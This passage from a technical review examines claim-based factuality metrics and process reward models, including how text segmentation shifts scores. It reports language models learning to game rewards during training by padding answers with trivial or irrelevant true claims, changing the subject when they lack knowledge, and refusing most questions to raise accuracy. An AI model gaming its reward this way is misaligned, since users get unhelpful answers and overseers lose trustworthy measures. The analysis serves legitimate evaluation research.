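Without Core, trivial text scores 29 points higher than ordinary text on biographies but only 0.2 points higher on medical questions, where ordinary text already scores high. Wanner and colleagues' finer extraction prompt reduces the 29-point gap to 22. GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 82.2%, although the model contains very little information about the people described, while its repetitive ones scored only 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that raising the score through repetition requires some knowledge of the subject, and repeating a wrong fact does lower the score.

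In a second test, Jiang and colleagues deliberately damaged good biographies. They rewrote each supported claim as a false one with 50% probability, merged the claims into a new text, and appended sentences from the fine-tuned models. With fewer than ten added sentences, the damaged texts scored higher than the originals on FActScore. This is plausible because if a biography has 16 true claims out of 30 and half of the true claims become false, adding 18 trivial true claims brings it to 26 out of 48, slightly above its original score. With Core, the damaged texts never scored higher than the originals.

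Core works between the extractor and the scorer. A model first checks which claims imply which others. Core then gives each claim a weight and searches for the set with the highest total weight, under two conditions: no claim in the set may imply another, and a chosen share of the set must follow from the source sentences. To find the weights, the developer lists statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "X is a person" and "X breathes", and a second model estimates how probable each claim $c$ is, given each listed statement $h$. The weight is

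$$w(c)=\min_h\big(-\log p(c\mid h)\big),$$

so a claim that any listed statement makes likely gets a low weight. Core discards claims that a listed statement implies outright.

This selection makes the score depend less on how the extractor splits the text. An extractor might turn one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into four claims, from "Michael Collins was a pilot" up to the full statement that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. The full statement implies the other three, so Core can keep only one of the four, and the weights favour the full one. The weights can also stop a writer who is unsure of a fact from getting credit by asserting both possibilities. A writer who claims both that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails gets one claim right out of two, for a precision of 1/2. If the extractor also returns the combined claim, Core can select that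 one, which is false, and the precision is 0.

Core has drawbacks. It lowered the scores of ordinary medical answers by 12 points, and it relies on a model to judge whether one claim implies another, although replacing that model hardly changed the scores (correlations of at least 0.98). The developer's list also has to suit the subject. More importantly, Jiang and colleagues trained their models to write badly by showing them examples. Their results therefore show which texts the metric overrates, but not whether a model trained on the score would learn to write them on its own.

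### True claims about something else

A claim can be informative, unique and true without answering the question:

- "Lovelace was born in London."
- "Lovelace was born in London, which lies on the Thames."

If the rest of the biography contains errors, the supported but irrelevant statement about the river raises the biography's precision. Amatya and colleagues call such a statement a filler claim. When they had a language model filter out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for every model that answered at length. The untrained Llama lost almost 7 points on biographies, more than any of the trained models, so this bias can appear without training on a factuality reward.

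These drops are upper bounds, because the filter also removed some claims it should have kept. Among audited claims on which the two annotators agreed, the filter was right about 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed. If the 55% rate held for all removed claims, the true drops would be a little over half as large.

Scores also depend on whether irrelevant claims count as failures or are left out. Min and colleagues' annotators labelled irrelevant claims separately, and the human-rated FActScore counts them as failures. Perplexity, the search assistant, scores 71.5% this way and would score about 85% if they were left out. ChatGPT would gain less, from 58.3% to about 65%, so the gap between them would grow from 13 points to 21. Perplexity would gain more because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was writing about.

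### Lists, dense phrases and hedges

The evidence on style is much thinner. Take two ways of presenting a singer's work:

- "Mindy Smith's singles include 'Come to Jesus' and 'One Moment More'."
- The line "Mindy Smith's singles:", with the two titles below it on lines of their own.

The prose version should yield two claims that name the singer. FActScore's code splits a text at every line break, then into sentences, and gives the extractor one piece at a time. In the list version, the extractor therefore receives only a bare title and must infer the writer's claim from it. VeriScore gives its extractor the neighbouring sentences too, but Amatya and colleagues found one list of Smith's singles from which it still extracted bare titles and marked them as supported. It marked the introductory statement, that she had released several singles, as unsupported. The list gained credit for the titles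 without a check on whether they were her singles. A stricter checker might reject the same titles, so neither this mechanism nor a single example can establish whether lists gain or lose.

Dense noun phrases have a similar problem:

- "The London-born mathematician and Babbage collaborator Ada Lovelace died in 1852."
- "Ada Lovelace was born in London. She was a mathematician. She worked with Babbage. She died in 1852."

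Each plain sentence states one complete claim. In the dense version, the extractor has to build three of the four claims from modifiers, and any it misses are left out of the count, whether they are true or false. Metropolitansky and Larson's test of VeriScore showed that such misses are common. A doubtful detail is therefore less likely to lower a precision score if the writer puts it in a modifier, but a true detail placed there may add nothing to an F1@K score.

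Dense phrasing can also inflate the number of claims. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a person has "excellent communication and interpersonal skills", and the list of claims may include one for each skill and a third for both together. Neither they nor Amatya and colleagues compared the same facts in dense and plain prose, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Hedged and evaluative sentences depend on whether the metric filters out what nobody can verify:

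- "Lovelace died in Paris."
- "Lovelace may have died in Paris."

VeriScore should extract the first sentence as a claim and find it unsupported. It may drop the second, hedged sentence as speculation, which would remove the penalty even though the reader still gets the wrong city. Hedging a true claim would remove its credit in the same way, so hedging raises the score only when the hedged claims are less reliable than the rest. An extractor might instead drop the "may" and treat both sentences alike. The effect of hedging, too, is inferred from how the scoring works and has not been measured.

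In a small sample of 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, Min and colleagues found five that were subjective. One was a critic's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman, which Perplexity had copied from Wikipedia. If the sample is typical, a filter that dropped all such claims would raise Perplexity's score from 71.5% to about 73%. Evaluative language therefore lowers scores slightly unless the metric filters it out. Another of the 30 claims was that little information was available about Zamfir Arbore, so a writer can lose points for admitting that a subject is obscure.

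### Recall against a list of important facts

Padding works because precision gives every supported claim the same credit, and F1@K asks only how many there are. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, instead ask which facts an answer ought to contain. Their method retrieves documents about the prompt, extracts facts from them, and merges near-duplicates. A language model then rates each reference fact $f$ from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question ($r_f$) and for salience, or importance to the topic ($s_f$). The weight of a fact is

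$$\text{imp}(f)=\alpha\,\frac{r_f-1}{4}+\beta\,\frac{s_f-1}{4},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two ratings. Importance-weighted recall is the total weight of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the reference facts.

Suppose the reference list for Lovelace has two facts. One is that she published notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843, rated 5 and 5, and the other is that she enjoyed horse racing, rated 2 and 2. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the weights are 2 and 0.5. An answer that covers only the notes gets 0.8 and one that covers only the racing gets 0.2, while unweighted recall would give both 0.5. Repeating a fact five times doesn't raise recall, because each reference fact counts once, and neither do remarks about the Thames unless they are on the list. The precision half of the score is still as easy to pad as before.

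Jafari and colleagues tested six models and found that they cover the most important facts better than the full set of facts. More text didn't guarantee a better result on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 8.1 claims per reference fact, with 44.4% recall and 28.6% precision. GPT-4o mini wrote 5.2 and had almost the same recall (42.6%) but higher precision (38.6%). Jafari and colleagues conclude that models generally do better on precision than on recall. This holds for their other two sets of prompts, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

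Absolute scores are hard to compare across studies. Llama 3.1 8B's biographies, checked against Wikipedia, had a precision of 8.0% in Jafari and colleagues' test and 14.0% in Amatya and colleagues' study, which covered a different set of people.

The method also depends on extraction because it uses VeriScore's approach to split both the answer and the reference documents. If the extractor splits the fact about Lovelace's notes into one claim about the date and one about the subject, each rated 5, the score for the answer about the notes rises from 0.8 to 0.89 and the score for the answer about racing falls from 0.2 to 0.11. Splitting can also change the ratings, since the prompt calls for rating each fact's importance relative to the others on the list.

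Coarse reference facts deny credit to partial answers, because an answer has to state or imply all of a fact to cover it. One example in the extraction prompt combines an actor's Golden Globe nomination with the award category, the role, the series and the year. An answer that mentions only the nomination would earn nothing, whereas a finer list would give it partial credit.

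## Do models learn to exploit claim-based rewards?

Models do learn to exploit claim-based rewards when the loophole is in the aggregation rule. Several teams have trained models on these rewards and found that the models' answers came to contain fewer claims, or more claims that were true but irrelevant. No published training run shows a model exploiting the segmenter, for example by changing its punctuation so that the same content yields a better list of claims.

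### When the reward is precision alone

Chen and colleagues give the fullest account in a 2026 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write ten answers to each of about 3,000 factual questions, then fine-tuned it on the answer to each question with the highest VeriScore precision. Next, they ran GRPO on another 4,000 questions, with four answers per question. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training, so they ran its extraction, searches and checks in parallel to cut this to under five seconds.

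Precision favours answers with few claims, and Chen and colleagues report that a model trained only for factuality learned to write much shorter answers. In their published figures, the loss of detail is clearest before reinforcement learning begins. Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers raised average precision on six benchmarks from 45.0% to 55.9%, but cut supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. The most precise answer tends to be short because removing false statements shortens an answer.

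A stricter reward shortened answers more. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for bad formatting and thin content. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being supported, an answer with 22 claims gets full marks about 10% of the time and one with 11 claims about 31%. In one run, a small Qwen model went from 22.6 claims per answer to 11.2 on LongFact, and from 16.6 to 5.2 on biographies. The share of biographies without an error rose from 5% to 44%. But the trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography prompts, and the evaluation counted a refusal as correct, so refusals may account for most of the 44%.

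Wang and colleagues then tried to restore the detail by adding a reward term that compared the number of claims with the number in the original model's answer. Answers grew longer late in training, but this variant had the lowest accuracy on all three benchmarks. A different term, which rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, did not increase the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original model's contained so many errors.

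Precision rewards don't always reduce the number of facts, though. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with FActScore as the reward. Their results are more mixed than their claim that such rewards consistently sacrifice recall for precision. Recall fell from 0.503 to 0.472 on LongWiki, a set of questions built from Wikipedia articles, but rose very slightly on the two other benchmarks where they measured it. In another run, they rewarded only the average truthfulness of the claims. Recall on LongWiki fell from 0.661 to 0.369 while precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall on the other two benchmarks again hardly changed. How many facts a model cuts seems to depend on the questions as well as the reward.

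### When models answer a different question

If the reward is changed to count supported claims, a model can increase it by adding correct facts about any subject. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, that details of his work weren't readily available, and that it could provide information on immigration law. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail but told the user almost nothing about Wildes.

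Chen and colleagues therefore designed a reward with three parts:

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer preferred to a reference answer}]$$

The first term is the near-precision fraction from earlier, with $S$ supported claims out of $T$. The second rewards detail, and the third adds $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer above one generated by the original Llama. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

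They trained a model on each of several versions of this reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
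| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone didn't produce the shortening that Chen and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper. The trained model's answers contained more supported claims than the original model's, but they did worse in the judge's evaluation, and Chen and colleagues found some of the facts less relevant to the question. Padding answers with easy facts about the general subject raises precision and could explain both changes.

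Adding the detail term made the problem worse. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose further, and the extra claims were mostly general statements that were true but less relevant. At λ = 0.01, however, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, whereas one point of precision adds about 0.01. Part of the difference between these two runs may therefore be chance. The last row gives stronger evidence that rewarding detail causes drift, because the detail weight was ten times larger there and the win rate fell below 50% despite the relevance term.

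Chen and colleagues' main result, 23.1 points more precision and 23% more supported claims, comes from a model rewarded for precision and relevance but not for detail. Detail increased unevenly, with supported claims rising from 36.8 to 37.2 on LongFact and from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory-Hard, a set of prompts chosen because models get most of the facts wrong. Factory-Hard supplied about two fifths of the total increase. It was also the only benchmark on which the judge preferred the original model, with the trained model's win rate at 47.1%. A model would gain the most reward from drifting to an easier subject on these prompts, although these averages can't show that this one did.

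Other training runs partly support this finding. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that models trained on a VeriScore reward exploited it by adding correct but irrelevant information and by replacing details with broad, trivially true statements. Its evidence is a set of example outputs, and it proposes a rival reward. In contrast, when Li and colleagues added the number of claims to their FActScore reward, the win rate on LongFact rose from 30% to 70%. Their judge ranked answers on factuality and comprehensiveness, while the GPT-4o judge in Chen and colleagues' study assessed how well an answer followed the instruction. A long answer that strays off topic could do well with the first judge and badly with the second.

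### An independent reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods, including Chen and colleagues' reward. They retrained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them on biographies, Alpaca-Fact and two sets of short questions. None of the methods was significantly better than the untrained model overall. The gains from Chen and colleagues' reward mostly disappeared:

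| Prompts | Study | Precision before and after | Supported claims before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Chen and colleagues | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 |
| Biographies | Amatya and colleagues | 35.8% → 36.9% | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Alpaca-Fact | Chen and colleagues | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 |
| Alpaca-Fact | Amatya and colleagues | 61.9% → 64.7% | 20.0 → 18.1 |

These figures come from a run that left out the relevance term by mistake. A second run with the full reward behaved similarly. Its one significant gain was on biographies, where F1@20 was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model, after a filter removed irrelevant claims.

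The reproduction is too small to refute the original. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number. They trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to the model while its own weights stay fixed, whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so the policy had barely begun to optimise it. Precision on biographies was already 0.353 in the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, and was 0.342 afterwards. Amatya and colleagues also trained each method only once, and they acknowledge that a run with a tenth of the training budget does not test the method.

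The same limits apply to their finding about filler claims. Of the biographies from the model trained on the full reward, 36% contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking. But 36% was the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers; the highest was 46%. The average number of filler claims per biography also fell, from about 1.4 before training to 1.1 after. On Alpaca-Fact, filler rose from about 20% of supported claims before training to 25% after, but the relevance filter makes too many errors for that gap to mean much. So although the reward rises with filler, the study doesn't show that training on the reward produced the filler.

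The size of the payment is clear from individual answers. Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model said it wasn't sure it had any information about him, described what garden designers do, named some famous ones, and apologised for knowing nothing about Suarez. The precision term gave this answer 0.93. A request for the humorist Shaolin led to an account of the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84. Rangi Te Kanawa became the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, for 0.67. These answers come from the run without the relevance term, but at the published weight of 0.1 that term could hardly have changed the outcome:

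- A plain "I don't know" contains no claims, so it earns 0/(0 + 1) = 0.
- A real attempt at a biography with 27 claims and 35% precision earns 0.34, or 0.44 if the judge prefers it.
- The general answer about garden designers earns 0.93 even if the judge rejects it.

Suppose that GRPO samples three attempts at 0.44 and one general answer at 0.93, for an average of 0.56. Chen and colleagues' version of the algorithm subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so the general answer gets +0.37 and each attempt gets −0.12. Training would teach the policy to change the subject whenever it lacks information about the person. The relevance term can still help on familiar subjects, where the sampled answers differ less in precision and 0.1 is enough to decide between them. That would fit the higher win rates in Chen and colleagues' table.

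### Paying for refusals

A model has a reason to drift if the reward gives no credit for admitting ignorance, but it may stop answering if the reward gives too much. KnowRL, another of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives +2 for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. It also checks claims in the model's reasoning. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the average answer score for an attempt is $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is below 2/3.

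Four KnowRL runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of questions. Two skipped the supervised stage that normally comes first, one used a learning rate ten times higher than the paper's, and one did both. A run that followed the paper refused only 0.2% of the time, so what a model learns depends on the starting model and the training settings as well as the incentive.

The original KnowRL team also released a trained model. On 500 short questions, its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after, although it got only two questions right, down from nine. Accuracy rose because the model refused 93% of the questions and the metric leaves out refusals.

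### Sentence labels and length limits

Most of these rewards give one number to a whole answer. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) also trains on individual sentences. It uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each text, while other methods need pairs of texts to compare. A whole answer counts as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence only if the evidence supports every atomic claim in it. The sentence part of the training loss has twice the weight of the whole-answer part.

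This design scores claims but trains on sentences, which creates an incentive for short sentences. Take the sentence "Ada Lovelace, born in London in 1816, was a mathematician who worked with Charles Babbage." The year is wrong, so the whole sentence counts as bad, and training makes its three true claims less likely along with the false one. If the model writes the same four claims as four sentences, three of them count as good.

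As printed, Huang and Chen's formula for the whole-answer label has a separate loophole. Its recall term counts all claims, whereas the usual F1@K counts only supported ones. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 45, adding ten unsupported claims raises the score from 0.537 to 0.548 under the printed formula but lowers it from 0.414 to 0.387 under the usual one. The difference may be a mistake in the paper that isn't in the training code.

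The released FactAlign model shows little sign of exploiting the claim count. When Amatya and colleagues compared it with its base model, the total number of claims stayed at about 46 per answer, while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0. They didn't report the number of claims per sentence, which would show whether the model had learned to write shorter sentences. When they retrained a smaller model themselves, without the general-purpose preference data that Huang and Chen mix in, its F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401.

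Li and colleagues limit length directly. Their reward pays for covering a checklist of facts that the base model is known to express correctly, and for the average truthfulness of the claims. It also contains a length penalty. For an answer with $L$ tokens, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & L\le 850,\\[2pt] -\dfrac{L-850}{1198} & 850<L\le 2048,\\[6pt] -1 & L>2048.\end{cases}$$

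An answer of 1,449 tokens therefore loses 0.5. During training, responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700 and then levelled off, while the penalty stayed near zero. Li and colleagues credit the penalty with stopping the growth. The checklist may also have stopped it, because it contains only about 11 facts per question, each fact counts once, and the model covered about three quarters of them by the end. A run without the penalty would show whether the penalty was needed, but they report none.

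A penalty measured in tokens has the advantage of staying the same when the claim extractor is replaced. It also encourages the model to fit more claims into the same number of tokens, which would favour dense sentences, whereas FactAlign's labels favour short ones.

### Does anyone write for the segmenter?

In all the exploits so far, the model changes the content of its answer by making fewer claims, safer claims or claims about something else. To exploit the segmenter, a model would instead have to keep the content and change its form, for instance by splitting sentences, turning prose into a list or putting doubtful details where the extractor tends to miss them.

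Models have an incentive to exploit claim-based rewards. One sentence in the garden designer answer describes these professionals as considering the climate, the soil type and the desired look when they plan gardens. VeriScore's extractor turned it into four supported claims, which on their own would earn 4/5 from the precision term, compared with 1/2 if the sentence were scored as a single unit. The bare song titles and near-duplicates that VeriScore credited came from trained models, but nobody has shown that training made lists or duplicates more common.

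Amatya and colleagues' retraining of FactAlign comes closest to measuring a change in the form of answers. Average answer length fell from 705 to 593 words, while the number of claims rose from 7.7 to 10.0 per 100 words. A simpler explanation than reward exploitation is that the answers became less repetitive. The share that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%, and repetition adds words without adding much information. The denser text would also fit a model learning to put more claims in each sentence, but the reward metric got worse in this run, so any such change did not improve the reward.

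Some indirect evidence suggests that the gains in these studies don't depend entirely on one extractor. Chen and colleagues trained with a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the extractor and evaluated with VeriScore's fine-tuned one. Li and colleagues trained with an extractor that imitates Claimify and evaluated with FActScore's procedure, and precision still rose from 46.8% to 61.2%. Wang and colleagues describe their reward as a check of atomic claims, but the reward prompt they print labels whole sentences. Their gains also appeared when they evaluated claims. None of these studies also scored the same final answers with the training extractor, so their results don't show how much of the gain was lost in the switch. Extractors with similar prompts may also share the same weaknesses.

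Training may also have put little pressure on models to learn subtler exploits. Changing the subject can raise a reward from 0.34 to 0.93, a larger gain than most punctuation changes could produce. If the reward no longer favored changing the subject, training might favor exploiting the segmenter instead.

A controlled experiment could test this. The experimenter would train the same starting model on two rewards that differ only in the extractor, one coarse and one fine, with the same prompts, scorer, aggregation rule and number of steps, and several random seeds for each. Both extractors would then score the answers of every trained model. Suppose the gains over the starting model, in points of precision, came out like this:

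| | Scored with the coarse extractor | Scored with the fine extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the coarse extractor | +10 | +6 |
| Trained with the fine extractor | +5 | +9 |

Each model gains 4 points more with its own extractor than with the other one. A lenient extractor couldn't produce this pattern, because it would raise both models' scores. But the models might have learned to say different things, because the two extractors reward different content. One way to check would be to have a separate language model rewrite all the answers in one fixed style, without adding or removing facts, and have people verify a sample of the rewrites. The 4-point advantage would disappear after rewriting if it came from the form of the answers, and survive if it came from their content.

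The experiment also needs a control in which the reward has a known flaw. The experimenter could build in a flaw such as the rule in FActScore's code that skips sentences beginning with "Sure", train a model on that reward, and count how many false statements end up in such sentences. If the model never learned to exploit this flaw, a negative result with ordinary extractors would show only that the training was too short or too weak for the model to learn to exploit one.

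## Where does a reasoning step begin and end, and do step scores survive a different cut?

The developer chooses the claim extractor, but the output of the model being scored usually determines where its reasoning steps end. Most process reward models (PRMs) treat a line break as the end of a step, so a model that writes more line breaks receives more step scores for the same argument.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, define a process reward model (PRM) as a function that takes a solution and returns a list of text segments, each paired with its reward. The cut is part of this definition, so two developers who use the same scoring network but cut solutions differently have different PRMs. Under this definition, an ordinary reward for the whole response is a PRM with one step.

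### How developers mark steps

Cutting a solution into steps at line breaks takes one line of code. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) cuts 8,000 maths solutions at every double line break and scores each piece with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used open PRM. *PACR* (2025) starts a new step at a line break or at a full stop followed by a space, and attaches any fragment of fewer than five tokens to the step before it. In a numbered list, this rule would move the "2." that opens an item to the end of the previous item.

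Labels such as "Step 1" are easy to find, but the model has to write them. A developer can prompt the model for them, or fine-tune it to write them or to end each step with a special tag. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRPO* that labels work poorly for a model without such training. Many PRMs also need their own tag. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) insert a marker after each finished step and read the PRM's score there. The score depends on all the text before the marker and none after it.

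Code has its own natural units. *FunPRM* (2026) treats each function as a step.

In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) end a step where the model was unsure what to write, at the 2% of generated tokens to which it gave the lowest probability. They justify the 2% with a figure for the share of deep thinking in human thought, which they attribute to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In their maths data, only 2.7% of the cuts fall on line breaks, where the model is usually confident, so almost all the boundaries differ from those produced by cutting at each line. Mathematical expressions contain about 4% of the tokens but 21% of the cuts. In code, 80% of the cuts fall in comments, which make up 19% of the tokens.

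Ding and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many different next tokens are plausible. They take the five highest peaks in a solution and drop any that lie within ten tokens of an earlier one. A solution therefore has at most six pieces, whether it is 100 tokens long or 2,000. A fixed entropy threshold can instead make steps too short. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tried one and had to add a minimum length of 200, and it uses double line breaks for its own method.

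### One solution, cut three ways

Suppose adult tickets cost 12 pounds and child tickets cost half as much, and the question is what two adults and three children pay. The right answer is 42 pounds. A model writes two lines with a mistake in the second, and ‖ marks the cuts:

- **Line breaks, two steps:** Two adult tickets cost 2 × 12 = 24 pounds. A child's ticket costs half as much, so it costs 6 pounds. ‖ Three child tickets cost 3 × 6 = 16 pounds, so the total is 24 + 16 = 40 pounds.
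- **Sentences, three steps:** Two adult tickets cost 2 × 12 = 24 pounds. ‖ A child's ticket costs half as much, so it costs 6 pounds. ‖ Three child tickets cost 3 × 6 = 16 pounds, so the total is 24 + 16 = 40 pounds.
- **Uncertain tokens, four steps:** Two adult tickets cost 2 × 12 = 24 ‖ pounds. A child's ticket costs half as much, so ‖ it costs 6 pounds. Three child tickets cost 3 × 6 = 16 ‖ pounds, so the total is 24 + 16 = 40 pounds.

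The positions of the uncertain tokens are invented, but they match the kinds that Liu and colleagues report, which are the results of calculations and connecting words.

### What the score of a step means

In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain that a step's label can record either whether the step is correct or how likely the solution is to reach the right final answer from that point. This likelihood is usually called the step's value. The table gives both for the ticket solution, using error-free correctness labels and invented values.

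| Cut | Is the step correct? | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0 |
| Sentences | 1, 1, 0 | 0.7, 0.9, 0 |
| Uncertain tokens | 1, ?, 0, ? | 0.7, 0.8, 0.1, 0 |

The question marks stand for pieces with no clear verdict. One piece ends in "so", before its conclusion. The other adds 24 and 16 correctly, but the 16 is wrong.

**Merging correctness scores.** Cutting at line breaks merges the first two sentences into one step. A merged step is correct only if both parts are, so with a perfect scorer the minimum step score stays the same, as it did for claims, but the mean falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

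**Merging values.** A merged step ends where its second part ended, so it keeps that part's value and loses the first part's. In the table, 0.7 is dropped and 0.9 is unchanged. Merging can therefore change a solution's lowest score. For example, a correct solution with a valid but awkward substitution might have step values of 0.6, 0.3 and 1. Merging the last two steps leaves 0.6 and 1, which doubles the minimum from 0.3 to 0.6 although the solution is no better. If the steps were scored for correctness instead, they would all get 1 under either cut.

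The last step's score doesn't depend on where earlier steps were cut. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score whole solutions with Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of success. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error, the paper uses the lowest step score. *FunPRM* averages the step scores to choose among finished programs, and Li and colleagues average them for their standard PRM. Cutting a promising opening into more steps can raise this average, just as splitting true claims can raise factual precision.

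A step's value and its correctness often differ. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts look for the first wrong step in maths solutions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing an error was 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest olympiad-level set. Each of these flawed solutions ends with a value of 1 but has at least one step with a correctness score of 0.

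In practice, researchers usually estimate values by having a model finish the solution several times from the same point and measuring how often the answer is right. With 16 attempts per point, as in the data Li and colleagues trained on, the estimate for a true value of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.125, so two neighbouring steps with the same value will often get different labels. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu and colleagues made eight attempts and labelled a step 1 if any of them succeeded. A step with a true value of only 0.2 gets that label 83% of the time, so their PRM learns to predict roughly whether the model can still reach the right answer.

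### Rewarding the change in value

*PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) trains models that reason about images, and rewards each step for how much it raises the model's log-probability of the correct answer. These changes in log-probability telescope, so merging steps leaves their sum unchanged.

A different cut can still change the training signal. The *PACR* method, which Yoon and colleagues build on, discounts later gains per step, then rescales the results using the smallest and largest values for any step in the group of sampled solutions. The cut can change both the discounting and that range.

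Sullivan and Koller show that ordinary GRPO also assigns rewards to steps, although no developer chose where those steps begin and end. When several sampled solutions begin with the same words, the shared opening acts as a step, and its reward is the average final reward of the solutions that share it. If two solutions share an opening and only one of them is right, the opening gets a reward of 0.5. A third solution that shares only the first half of that opening would split it into two steps. Training with these step rewards produces the same model update as ordinary GRPO if the software averages over tokens and updates once per batch.

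### Cuts in the middle of a thought

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, argue that rigid cuts lead PRMs to penalise valid partial steps, because a cut can fall at an awkward point in the syntax. They consider the problem worst in code, where parts of a program are nested. Scoring every line breaks up that context, and scoring every function loses much of the detail that PRMs are meant to provide. They suggest that models could learn to mark their own boundaries, or that PRMs could score units of several sizes.

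They argue from how programs are built and don't measure how often such penalties occur. Their argument also applies more strongly to correctness than to value. Nobody can say whether "A child's ticket costs half as much, so" is correct, but we can have a model finish the solution from there and count how often it gets 42. A PRM trained only on complete lines may still misjudge the fragment, because its training data contained nothing like it.

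Outside mathematics, there may be no obvious rule for dividing reasoning into steps. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu and colleagues say that rule-based cutting is hard to use when a task's steps are difficult to define. They argue that such limitations, together with cost, hold back the wider use of PRMs, and cite the technical report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025.

### Evening out the steps in ProcessBench

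ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models. Some models used double line breaks so often that the steps were short and logically incomplete, while others put several parts of an argument into one long paragraph. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues worried that annotators couldn't apply one standard to steps this uneven. They replaced every line break with a space and asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model, to insert new double line breaks without changing the words. It altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team removed any whose final answer had changed.

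*LSR-Ben* (2026), a newer benchmark for logical and scientific reasoning, does the same. A manual check of 360 samples found that steps had become more uniform in size and fewer were incomplete. Some developers also even out the steps in training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues mention two methods, CFPRM and HRM, that merge neighbouring steps.

Reformatting makes the human labels more consistent, but it also removes variation that a PRM has to handle in use. When a PRM scores the output of a model in training, the line breaks are the model's own and have not been standardized. A good result on ProcessBench therefore shows that a PRM can find errors in reformatted steps, but is little evidence of how it handles steps as the model wrote them.

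The cut also affects how hard the test is. A PRM must identify the first wrong step or indicate that there is none, so a random guess on the ticket solution is right one time in three when it is cut into two steps and one time in five when it is cut into four. Even with tidy steps, experts often disagreed. Among solutions that turned out to contain an error, the first three annotators agreed on 66.7% of the grade-school ones and 47.8% of those in the hardest set. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions because too few annotators agreed.

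### Do longer steps score higher?

If a PRM gives longer steps higher scores, merging two steps will raise their scores regardless of what they contain. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, tested part of this by lengthening reasoning steps without changing their meaning or correctness. They either duplicated text or had a language model rewrite the steps more wordily. They report that the same PRM consistently scored the longer versions higher than the originals, and they plot scores against lengths.

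Their correction changes the score $r$ of a step to

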